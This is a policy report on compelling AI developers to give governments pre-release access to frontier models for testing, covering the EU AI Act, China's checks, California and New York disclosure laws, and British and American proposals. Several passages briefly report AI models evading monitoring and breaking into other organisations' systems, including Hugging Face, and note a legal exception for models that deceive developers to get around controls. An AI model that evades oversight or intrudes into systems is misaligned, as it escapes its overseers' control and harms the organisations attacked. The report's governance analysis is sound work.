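It is less clear that the pledges caused the access. The more specific pledges have a better record. For months after Bletchley, three large developers failed to provide pre-release access, while regular testing followed the American memoranda. But a company willing to sign a specific agreement probably already wants to be tested. Developers get free expert help in finding flaws, some protection from criticism, and better relations with governments that buy their products and could regulate them. These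 benefits would exist without a pledge, and they would do little to persuade a company that expected an embarrassing result.

Access was weakest when a company or government had a reason to withhold it. AISI got late access to an experimental model that Google was in a hurry to release. In another case, the White House wanted access first, and AISI got none until the White House changed its mind. CAISI is better placed than AISI because its parent department can put pressure on American developers, but that leverage depends on the administration in office, not on anything the companies signed.

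Nobody can calculate how often developers have kept their promises, because there is no public list of the models they did not submit. Evaluators and companies tend to announce the tests that took place. Refusals became known when journalists reported them, or when observers noticed that a company's launch announcement did not mention AISI. Developers could fix this without any new law, and remain free to refuse testing, by stating for every release whether they had offered the model to AISI and CAISI, how many days before launch, and their reason if they had not.

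## Laws that already compel access

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring access by law, because it lets officials demand access to a model, test it for large-scale dangers and fine a developer that refuses. China examines models before the public can use them, but mainly to check the content of their answers. California and New York require developers to disclose information about their models but do not give officials the right to test them.

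### What the EU can demand

The AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose AI models apply to those with "systemic risk", broadly those that took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train. Developers must evaluate these models, reduce the risk of large-scale harm, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. According to the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever it is based. The European Commission enforces these rules, mostly through the AI Office.

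Article 91 lets the Commission request the technical documentation that a developer must keep, along with any other information it needs to judge whether the developer is complying. The Commission does not have to suspect a breach, but its request must state its purpose, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* treats this power as the basis of the whole enforcement system, since the AI Office cannot assess a developer without reliable information.

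Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself, after consulting the AI Board, a committee of member states' representatives. It can do so if the information it gathered under Article 91 was not enough to settle whether the developer was complying, or if it needs to investigate systemic risks at EU level, particularly after a "qualified alert" from the Act's scientific panel of 60 independent experts. The AI Office can run the evaluation itself, or the Commission can appoint independent experts to do it. The Commission can request access to the model through an interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

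Article 92 does not mention weights, but Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755 of July 2026 lists them, along with source code, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the means to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. Access can extend to everything the developer's own employees can access. The Act's phrase "further appropriate technical means" is broad, which would weaken any argument by a developer that the Commission went further than the Act allows.

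The Commission's decision must specify what access the Commission wants and by when. It can set a minimum speed, so a developer cannot comply by offering a connection too slow for serious testing. It can also require the developer to switch off any logging of the evaluators' work, which would help protect secret test questions on the developer's servers. On paper, these powers go well beyond what the voluntary agreements promise AISI or CAISI. The main limit is that the access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, so a developer could object to handing over weights for a test that works just as well through an interface.

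The rules on independent experts may exclude some of the best-qualified people. The Commission must take into account any contract an expert has had with a developer over at least the previous 12 months. METR and Apollo Research have both recently worked inside developers, which could count against them.

Article 78 requires everyone involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets, explicitly including source code. It makes an exception for certain disclosures that EU trade secrets law permits, such as those that expose wrongdoing in the public interest. Outside experts have the same duty of confidentiality. The Commission must check their security arrangements before appointing them and can dismiss those who let their security lapse.

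Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a developer to meet its basic duties, such as documentation, to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can ask the developer to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The article attaches no such condition to restricting or withdrawing a model, so a developer that blocks the evaluation to avoid a request to reduce risk could leave the Commission with only the harsher measures. A developer can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding before closing the matter.

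Article 101 lets the Commission fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act's rules, answers a request badly, ignores a measure or fails to give access to a model. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. The article also refers in passing to periodic penalty payments, which build up until a company complies, but the sentence that gives the Commission its power to penalize developers mentions only fines. It is therefore unclear whether the Commission could charge a developer for each day it withheld a model.

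### How the EU has used its powers

The rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026. Models already on the market when the rules took effect have until August 2027 to comply.

The EU amended the Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus package. The package delayed the rules for high-risk systems, added two prohibitions and gave the AI Office new enforcement powers, according to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*. The AI Office can now also enforce the rules for AI systems whose provider made the underlying model, and for systems built into very large platforms and search engines, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Commission's annotated text of the Act marks no changes to Articles 91, 92, 93 or 101.

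The European Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues" as its first tool of choice and reserves its formal powers for when these are not enough. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the requests covered cybersecurity and physical security. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, she added that the Commission wanted to know how much access developers give external evaluators and what they do with outside safety recommendations.

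The incidents in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems have become the first real test of the Act. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but it judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). If the companies' formal answers are also insufficient, the AI Office will have its first ground for an evaluation. In November the Commission asked for more information, including about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

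By early December the Commission was reportedly preparing to investigate both companies formally, possibly starting that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). There is no public sign that the AI Office has used Article 92 on any model, so nobody yet knows how quickly it could get access or whether a developer would resist.

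Lawyers also disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. It exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, and both companies' models were being tested at the time. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The exemption's wording seems to favor the view that the Act does not cover them. If that view is right, the AI Office has little authority over the stage at which the most alarming incidents of 2026 took place.

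The exemption also matters for pre-deployment evaluation. The European Commission should learn of the most powerful models early, because its guidance says developers must report such a model once they know they are building one. The July regulation also allows an urgent interim order to keep a model off the market if there appears to be a breach and a risk of serious damage. But no article requires developers to submit each new model for testing before launch. The AI Office has a legal right to test models, which AISI lacks, but it does not routinely test them before release as AISI does.

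### What the code of practice adds

The EU AI Act largely lets developers decide how to evaluate their models. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, is much more specific. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to have independent external evaluators test models with systemic risk before release. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

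Under the code, evaluators should also have enough time to test, for example 20 working days, and, where appropriate, access to the model's activations, gradients and chain of thought, and to a version with the fewest safeguards. After release, the developer should give some outside evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to its least restricted counterpart. The developer may not train on their tests without permission.

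None of this guarantees a government access. The developer chooses the evaluators, who can all be private organisations, and sends the AI Office a report on the model and its risks. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, the Future Society and other campaign groups complained that the most demanding obligations depend on developers' own declarations. They urged the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, and to move from requesting information to evaluating models and, if necessary, imposing fines and removing models from the market.

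Signing the code is optional. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed in 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. A signatory can show that it complies with the Act by following the code, and the Commission takes the signatory's commitments into account when setting a fine. A developer that does not sign has the same legal duties but must show compliance another way, and can expect more questions from the Commission. Articles 91 and 92 apply whether or not a developer has signed, so the Commission can demand access to a model from Meta or OpenAI on the same grounds.

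### China's checks before release

In China, a company needs acceptance from the national internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), before it can launch a chatbot. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply this rule to services offered to the public that could influence opinion or mobilise people, which covers almost any general chatbot. The company must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the CAC. Models that a company uses only internally are exempt.

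The algorithm filing is mostly a form covering the type of algorithm, its use, and the company's own assessment of its risks. The security assessment takes much more work. The company tests its model against a published standard and sends the results to the local office of the CAC, along with documents such as its data-labelling rules, blocked keywords and test questions. Officials also get accounts or an interface so they can ask the model their own questions.

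A technical standard issued in 2024 indicates what Chinese regulators look for. It called for at least 2,000 test questions across 31 risks, starting with content that violates "core socialist values" and including discrimination, commercial misconduct and violations of personal rights. The model had to refuse at least 95 percent of a set of forbidden questions. It also had to answer at least 95 percent of a set of questions about sensitive but permitted subjects, such as China's political system and history, so a company could not pass by making its model refuse everything.

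Officials can also inspect a service after launch. The company must then explain the source, size and types of its training data, how people labelled the data, and how the algorithm works. It must give the inspectors whatever technical and data support they need, and they must keep the company's secrets.

China therefore requires every public chatbot to undergo an examination before launch, which the EU does not. But officials normally receive only black-box access and paperwork, not the weights or source code. They also look for different dangers from AISI, which removes a model's refusals to find out whether it could break into a company's network. In the Chinese test, refusing counts in a model's favour, so a model could pass and still be capable of a serious cyberattack. This is a particular weakness for the many open-weight Chinese models, whose refusals are easy to remove. A voluntary,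 government-backed AI safety framework discusses weapons and loss of control, but companies do not have to pass a test for either to launch a chatbot.

### Disclosure in California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Each must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, meaning roughly those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It must also publish a report with every new frontier model, summarising its risk assessments and stating how far outside evaluators were involved, though it may lawfully report that none were.

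The developer must also give the state some information that it need not publish. It must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services and, normally every three months, send the office a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally. The summaries are an advance because few other laws cover internal use, but the developer decides what to test and writes the summaries itself.

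New York's RAISE Act, which the state amended in 2026 to follow SB 53 closely, takes effect in January 2027. It differs from SB 53 mainly in its deadlines, recipients and penalties.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Incident reports due | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours |
| State body that receives them | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
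| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Right to test a model | None | None |

SB 53 follows an approach that *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) called "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, explains that governments do not yet know enough about AI risks to prescribe detailed rules, but could be too late if they wait for certainty. SB 53 therefore lets companies design their own precautions, requires them to disclose evidence, and allows public bodies to check the companies' claims. The Carnegie report calls the law "a critical first step" and notes that it has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

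So far, SB 53 relies more on trusting developers than on verifying what they say. Legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits before passing the law, and state officials cannot test a model without the developer's consent. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) warned that without third-party verification, the state might enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. That seems right, because officials who see only a developer's summary will struggle to spot a subtle omission. Disclosure still has some value, because a developer can now face a penalty for publishing a false statement about catastrophic risk, and employees and journalists can compare its conduct with its written promises.

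Singer and colleagues want California to strengthen its system for evaluating models and to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. The law's definition of a critical safety incident could leave gaps in that information, because most of it requires death, injury or catastrophic harm. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI's models evaded monitoring and broke into Hugging Face without injuring anyone, so whether the law required a report would depend on how one reads that exception.

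The Carnegie report also identifies choices California has not yet made, including which companies to cover, how detailed the frameworks should be and how to sort through incident reports. More detailed frameworks would make broken promises easier to spot, but would not let officials find dangers the developer had missed, which is the main benefit of access.

### If a developer refuses to hand over source code

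Suppose officials suspect that a filter on a public model does not work as its developer described. They want to read the filter's source code, and the developer refuses.

In the EU, the dispute could go through these stages:

1. The AI Office discusses the filter with the developer and then requests documents under Article 91. If the developer does not reply, the Commission can send a second request, and a company that ignores that one risks a fine, according to Euractiv.
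2. If the documents do not settle the question, the AI Office consults the AI Board. The Commission then issues a decision under Article 92 that demands the code, gives reasons and sets a deadline.
3. The developer can ask for more time or challenge the decision in the EU's courts. It might argue that officials could test the filter from outside, or that a filter is not part of the model. A challenge does not normally suspend the deadline.
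4. If the deadline passes, the Commission can open proceedings and send the developer its preliminary findings. The developer gets at least 21 days to respond, in no more than 50 pages, before the Commission decides on a fine. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.
5. The Commission can also ask the developer to restrict or withdraw the model, and fine it for ignoring that request. In an urgent case it could order interim measures before opening proceedings.

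Articles 91 to 93 do not let officials search the developer's offices and take the code, so a company willing to pay the fine or leave the European market could withhold it.

If the model has not yet launched, the CAC can simply withhold its acceptance until it is satisfied. After launch, it can demand an explanation of how the filter works, order the company to correct the problem, and suspend the service if the company refuses. The measures do not mention source code, so a company could offer an explanation instead of the code, though few Chinese companies would want to dispute this with their regulator. If the service came from abroad, the CAC could have it blocked.

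In California, refusing would not violate SB 53. The attorney general would need evidence of a separate breach, such as a materially false statement about the filter in the developer's published framework. Such evidence could justify a subpoena or a lawsuit, in which a judge might order the developer to produce the code under a confidentiality order. From January, New York's attorney general will be in much the same position. Either state could get the code this way only after it had reason to believe the developer had broken the law, and probably long after the model's release.

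## British and American proposals for a legal duty

Neither Britain nor the United States has a general law that lets officials demand a frontier model for testing, but legislators in both countries want one. The most detailed American bill would make developers hand over code and weights on request, and would ban the release of a model whose developer refused. In October 2026, British ministers proposed powers to inspect AI companies, as an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. A month later, a committee of MPs identified the lack of statutory access to models as one of ten gaps in the country's safety rules.

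### What a duty has to settle

A law that only required developers to cooperate with government testing would leave a reluctant company much to dispute. To avoid this, the law would need to specify at least which models it covers, what developers must show, when and to whom they must show it, what confidentiality rules apply, what the penalty is for refusal, and whether officials can delay a release.

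It is hard to define which models the duty should cover. A threshold based on computing power, like those in the EU and California, stops a company from avoiding the duty by calling a model "experimental", the label Google gave Gemini 2.5 Pro. But computing power is only a rough guide to danger, because a developer can train a small model on a large one's answers and get much of the large model's ability with far less computing. The law could instead cover every model made by a developer above a certain size, though this would require some unnecessary tests.

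The law also has to list what developers must show officials, since "white-box access" has no agreed meaning. The list could be long, and officials would not have to use all of it for every test.

A duty that begins at public release gives officials little more than any customer gets. If it begins some weeks earlier, they can test a model before the public can use it. They would still miss accidents during internal testing, such as the July break-in at Hugging Face, unless the duty also covered models that only the developer's staff use.

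Developers could give the model to a research institute, which has the expertise to test it, or to a regulator, which can impose penalties. Making one body responsible for both testing and enforcement could make developers less candid with the researchers. Whoever tests the model needs confidentiality rules that cover storage as well as disclosure, particularly if the law entitles officials to a copy of the weights.

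The penalty has to be large enough to matter to a very rich company. A ban on releasing the model until the developer complies would probably work better than most fines. A law could include such a ban without also giving the government the power to stop a release because of what the tests found.

### Britain's promised bill

British politicians have discussed legislation since AISI first had trouble getting access to models. In 2024 the Commons science committee was concerned by reports that developers had not given the institute the pre-release access they had agreed to at Bletchley. The committee's chair, Greg Clark, said the next government should be ready to legislate quickly if regulators lacked the powers they needed, according to Computer Weekly.

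Labour won the election that July after promising binding regulation of the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. In its reply to the committee, the new government agreed that AI-specific legislation was necessary and said it would soon consult on binding rules, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. The government also promised to put AISI on a statutory footing.

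The second promise, to give AISI a statutory footing, meant establishing it by act of Parliament. That would make it harder for a minister to close, but the act need not give AISI the power to demand anything. The government's stated aim was to strengthen AISI's role in *voluntary* collaboration with developers.

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said in November 2024 that the bill would make the companies' voluntary agreements legally binding. This would have achieved little unless the agreements changed. Under the Seoul commitments, for example, companies consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", which would be very easy to satisfy as a legal duty. Ministers would have had to write new terms and defend them to companies that had accepted the old ones partly because they were vague.

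The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill, partly to stay in line with the Trump administration. No frontier AI law had followed by November 2026.

The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank founded by the former prime minister, has argued for a narrow bill on frontier safety. *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* recommends making AISI a technical body at arm's length from ministers. It opposes turning AISI into a regulator, arguing that this would threaten AISI's standing as a trusted, independent source of expertise. The bill would delegate technical decisions, including those about model access, which would make the law easier to update as models change. But a duty of access has no practical content until somebody decides what developers must show, and developers would have a strong interest in influencing that decision after public attention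 had moved on.

Pressure for a law grew again after the Hugging Face break-in. On 4 September 2026, Chi Onwurah, who now chairs the science committee, asked the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, whether voluntary commitments were still enough or whether he was considering "additional statutory requirements". Her letter appears in the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). Ten days later, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) discussed regulators testing AI products before they reach the market, in its chapter on problems with existing protections. The government missed its November deadline to reply to that report.

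*UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that ministers were still divided in October over how far the rules should go, and even over which risks they should address.

### The amendment to the cyber security bill

The government then took a less direct route, tabling an amendment on 19 October to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which deals with the security of essential services and their suppliers. According to Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, the clause as tabled would leave ministers largely free to decide when to inspect an AI company, run tests on its platform or order it to run its own tests. Ministers could impose sanctions on a company that did not comply, wherever it was based.

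The clause would apply to AI developers through their customers. If an energy company or a data center uses a model, the bill could cover both the model and its developer as a critical supplier. This coverage is broad, since large companies increasingly depend on a few developers' models. It is also an awkward basis for testing before release, because customers are not yet using the model. The government might address this by treating the developer itself as the supplier and asking to see whatever it plans to sell next, but the developer could reply that it is not yet supplying an unreleased model to anyone.

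The government describes a more limited purpose, which is to learn how cybersecurity incidents involving AI happen and prevent them from happening again, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Given that purpose, officials would mostly use the power after an incident. It would also be of doubtful use for testing whether a model helps with biological weapons, which is not a cybersecurity matter. Secondary legislation and a consultation with industry would follow, so companies would have a chance to shape the details.

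The government also promised to share information abroad only with partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, whose other members are the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. That deals with part of the confidentiality problem, but an American developer might still object to European governments learning about its weaknesses.

Smith, who opposes the clause, is right to complain about the procedure, because powers this broad deserved more time for scrutiny. The government introduced the clause at the last stage at which Parliament could make substantial changes, and she expected 26 October to be the only day with a real chance to examine it.

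Her other main argument is that Britain depends on American and Chinese models and that regulatory friction already delays them. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11 percent in the EU. Britain had no frontier AI law during this period, so its 7 percent must have other causes. The figures suggest that developers hold products back from markets with more rules, but they don't show how much a duty of access would add to the delays.

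### What the Commons committee found

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee opened an inquiry into AI on 13 October. Former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic explained the safety concerns that had led them to leave, and immediately afterwards MPs put this evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. AISI and senior officials appeared last, according to the committee's announcement, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

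Five weeks later, on 18 November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published its first report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The report calls AISI's work "invaluable" but identifies three things that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee: that AISI will get new models before release, that it will hear about incidents, and that a company will act when its own safety assessment differs from the public one.

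The last of these would remain a problem even with perfect access. AISI could test a model for months and conclude that it was dangerous, and the developer could still release it. The committee therefore treats the lack of statutory powers for model access and the lack of powers to restrict or halt deployment as separate gaps, and makes recommendations on both.

Several of the other eight gaps affect how useful access would be:

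- Britain has not defined which harms and levels of risk are acceptable, so an evaluator has no official standard against which to judge a result.
- Developers do not have to produce evidence that a model is safe before they release it. If they did, evaluators could spend their time checking that evidence instead of starting from nothing.
- Controls on training, containment and internal use are insufficient, which leaves out the stage at which the Hugging Face incident occurred.
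- Britain has no mandatory incident reporting, so officials might not know which models to ask for.
- Safeguards for irreversible release are too weak. For an open-weight model, a test before release is the last one that can prevent copies from spreading.

The committee also wants a regulator separate from AISI. Developers could then keep discussing their models with AISI's researchers, who could not fine them. The separation would be hard to maintain. The regulator would have to either hire its own technical staff, whom AISI already struggles to find in sufficient numbers, or rely on AISI's findings. If it relied on AISI, developers would know that anything they showed the researchers might reach the regulator. With an agreed rule on what AISI must pass on, such as evidence of a serious and unrepaired danger, developers would at least know what would be shared.

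MPs from three parties sit on the committee, which gives the report some weight, but the government does not have to accept its recommendations. The committee acknowledges that American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models outside Britain's "jurisdictional reach". It thinks Britain may need to combine domestic legislation with a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights for the public, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention.

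### AISI's letter and the government's position

AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Burnham on 29 November. They raised the doubts about current safety techniques described earlier, and warned that AI companies were speeding up development by using AI to build their next models. They stressed how uncertain they were, but thought that unless something changed, AI could improve faster than people's ability to "oversee and control" it.

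Burnham read this to a committee of senior MPs the next day. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, took part in the session and published a transcript, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). The passages Burnham read out are about the danger and contain no request for new powers. They are still relevant to the case for a duty, because an institute that must wait for a company's consent will find it harder to keep up as development accelerates.

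Burnham set out four principles. Humans should stay in control of AI, developers should be transparent about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should verify that developers are managing the risks, and AI should serve the public good. He said the experts might work inside the developers. This wording does not require them to be government evaluators, so private organisations that developers have chosen to admit, such as METR, could satisfy it.

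Byrne then asked whether developers would accept the principles, given that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's evidence. Burnham replied that he had been talking to the companies, including Anthropic, and that some people there had told him "intervention is needed". That is encouraging, but supporting intervention in general commits a company to much less than agreeing to show officials a particular model by a particular date. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), Burnham wants a G20 agreement but accepts that the world cannot wait until the leaders' summit in November 2027 to act.

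The British government has not promised a frontier AI bill, but it has promised to legislate "wherever necessary". Narayan (2026) made the promise in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech at Imperial College London on 12 October, and said the government would not look to law alone. He compared the present to the Industrial Revolution, when Parliament passed laws to protect children in factories but the state could not enforce them. In 1833 it appointed four inspectors for thousands of mills.

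Narayan concluded that a government needs expert institutions as well as laws. His example also supports the case for a duty, because the 1833 act gave the inspectors a right to enter the factories, and AISI has no equivalent right.

### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It has not become law, but it settles more of the parts of a duty than any of the British proposals. It would cover systems that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and require their developers to take part in a testing program run by the Department of Energy. On request, a developer would have to provide:

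- the system's underlying code
- its training data
- its weights or other adjustable parameters
- the software that puts the system to use
- detailed information about its training, architecture and other aspects

Officials with the weights and the code to run them could carry out any white-box test without asking the developer for anything more. The list is weaker on the company's conduct, because it omits interviews with staff and records of who approved a release, which evaluators would need to find out whether a developer had ignored its own warnings.

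The department would run classified tests, try to break the safeguards, and arrange third-party assessments. It would look for dangers such as loss of control or an adversary using the system as a weapon, and give each developer a formal report. It would also recommend a permanent oversight system to Congress. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

No developer could release a covered system without complying, and the fine for a violation would be at least $1 million a day. For a company with annual revenue of $36.5 billion, or $100 million a day, the minimum fine would be 1 percent of revenue, so the ban on release is the more serious threat.

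That ban depends on whether the developer has cooperated, not on how the model performed. A company that handed over everything could release a model that did alarmingly well on a cyberattack test, unless Congress passed another law or officials found another power to use. The bill therefore mostly imposes a duty of access, and is much less like a licensing system than its penalties might suggest. Developers would still want a deadline for the tests, because slow officials could delay a launch almost as effectively as a veto.

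Choosing the Energy Department has advantages. It oversees the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, so it has secure buildings, scientists with security clearances and long experience of keeping secrets. But CAISI already knows the developers and has tested their models, and Congress would need to decide how the two should divide the work.

The demand for weights is the bill's most questionable feature. A requirement to "provide" them suggests that the department would receive copies, and storing several developers' models in one place carries a risk of theft. Congress could instead have officials test models on the developers' own computers and let them take a copy only as a last resort, if a developer obstructed the tests.

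### Other American proposals

On 29 September 2026, the day six companies signed the White House accord, one senator blocked a separate attempt to pass a bill for mandatory safety reviews. The attempt relied on unanimous consent, a quick procedure that any of the 100 senators can stop by objecting. An objection does not defeat the bill, and it does not show how the other 99 senators would have voted.

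Proposals to write CAISI into law have attracted wider support, probably because they would require less of developers. In 2024, a Senate committee approved the Future of AI Innovation Act and a House committee approved the AI Advancement and Reliability Act. Each would have given the American institute, or a successor to it, a statutory basis, but neither passed before that Congress ended. Like the British promise of a statutory footing, the bills would have protected the evaluator from being abolished or redirected by the next administration, but they left testing voluntary and would not have helped it if a developer refused. The protection would still have had some value, given CAISI's loss of two directors in 2026 and the reported plan to have its officials answer to the White House.

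ARI and 19 other organisations, from Consumer Reports to the Institute for Family Studies, asked for much more in a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September. Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act, was one of the individual signatories. The groups want the government, not the companies, to set binding safety standards, and they want federal law to act as a minimum that states can exceed. They also demand mandatory, independent audits, but do not specify who would do the auditing or what auditors could see. Congress could meet that demand with private auditors who never shared a model with CAISI.

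The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) more modestly aims to improve the voluntary review that Trump's June order created. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) helps set the classified standard for a "covered frontier model" and decides which models meet it. Mingyan Liu, who wrote the proposals, objects that no outsider can catch a mistake.

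She recommends using federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as independent assessors. They already have secure facilities and technical staff, and they do not depend on money from the developers they would assess. Government agencies would still make the final decision. But the centers depend on federal contracts, so they would be better protected from the industry's influence than from the administration's. Adding another assessor would also take time, and the review can last at most 30 days.

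The order sets no public criteria for choosing the "trusted partners", mainly companies that run critical infrastructure, that can get a model before the public does. Liu's other recommendation is that NIST publish criteria after consulting the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency. None of this would require a developer to submit a model.

### September 2026 under each proposal

AISI's loss of access in September 2026 is a hard test for these proposals because the main obstacle was a request from the White House. The table shows how each proposal might have changed the result.

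| Proposal | Who would examine models | If a developer refused | Likely effect in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | US Department of Energy | No release, and at least $1 million a day | Compulsory American tests, but no access for AISI |
| 2024 bills on the American institute | CAISI or its successor | No penalty | None for AISI |
| Coalition letter | Independent auditors | Congress would decide | Audits of the new models, with no guaranteed role for AISI |
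| Federation of American Scientists | Federal agencies and research centers | No penalty | A better-checked American review, and the same wait for AISI |
| British cyber security amendment | British government | Sanctions | A possible legal claim, if it covered unreleased models |
| Commons committee | A British public body | Possible limits on release | A legal claim to the models before their British release |

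None of the American proposals would have helped AISI, and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill might have made its position worse, because developers required to satisfy the Energy Department first would have had a stronger reason to keep AISI waiting. The bill would have been more useful in March 2025, when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experiment and, according to Time, gave it to AISI only afterwards. If the model exceeded the computing threshold, Google would have had to join the testing program before releasing it, even as an experiment, although American officials rather than AISI would have done the testing.

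If Britain had had a law, AISI or a new regulator could have enforced it in September. Anthropic and OpenAI would then have faced a legal demand from the British government that conflicted with an informal request from the American one. They could have asked the White House for an exception, or avoided the conflict by launching later in Britain. Mythos 5.1 would have been the hardest case, because Anthropic offered it only to American organisations and could have argued that British law shouldn't apply to a model with no British users.

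## The arguments for and against making access compulsory

Most people on both sides of this debate want governments to test frontier models. They disagree about whether a legal duty would give evaluators better access than the voluntary agreements do, or would damage a relationship that works fairly well.

### Arguments for a duty

Supporters of compulsory access object above all to companies choosing what their examiners see. Brundage and colleagues distrust companies "checking their own homework" and add that developers can substantially influence when an outside assessment happens, what it covers and what the assessor publishes. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), safety claims rest entirely on tests run by the companies themselves or by assessors they have picked. That is an exaggeration, since AISI and CAISI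 design their own tests, but the developer still chooses which version of the model they test and when.

British MPs encountered this discretion in December, when Liam Byrne's committee asked Anthropic for the full text of METR's heavily redacted November report. Anthropic refused, because the redacted parts could help other developers. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, Byrne (2026) then asked for a copy in confidence by 11 December and wrote that the company's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI firms put competition ahead of public safety. Anthropic could fairly reply that METR, which carried out the examination, had seen the redacted material. A duty to let AISI test models would not have given Byrne the report, but a law could entitle a named committee or regulator to read such reports in confidence.

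A duty would also bind companies that do not volunteer. The Next Web's *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models* points out that a developer that found a dangerous ability in its model could lawfully refuse to submit the model to CAISI and release it anyway. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) lists the questions MPs drew up for their October hearing, including whether companies should "decide for themselves" which models need independent testing.

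Opponents can answer that few companies have refused. AISI had tested more than 30 models by April 2026, according to a parliamentary answer (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). The government told the Commons that AISI was one of the only labs in the world to have engaged with all the frontier companies before deployment (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*). Neither statement includes the number of models the companies withheld. Still, if companies keep volunteering, a legal duty will change little and will serve mainly as insurance against a developer that would prefer not to share an alarming result.

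Supporters also want equal rules so that cooperating with AISI doesn't put a developer at a disadvantage. Suppose two developers plan to launch similar models in the same week, and only one gives AISI 20 working days to test its model. If AISI finds a flaw, that developer spends more weeks fixing it while its rival signs up customers.

It would not do so if the rival were beyond the law's reach. David Sacks made a similar point in July, after the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which largely caught up with the best American models. He wrote that the rest of the world "won't play by our rules". A law could partly address this by applying to any company that sells a model in the country, as the EU's does, but it could not stop people from downloading open weights.

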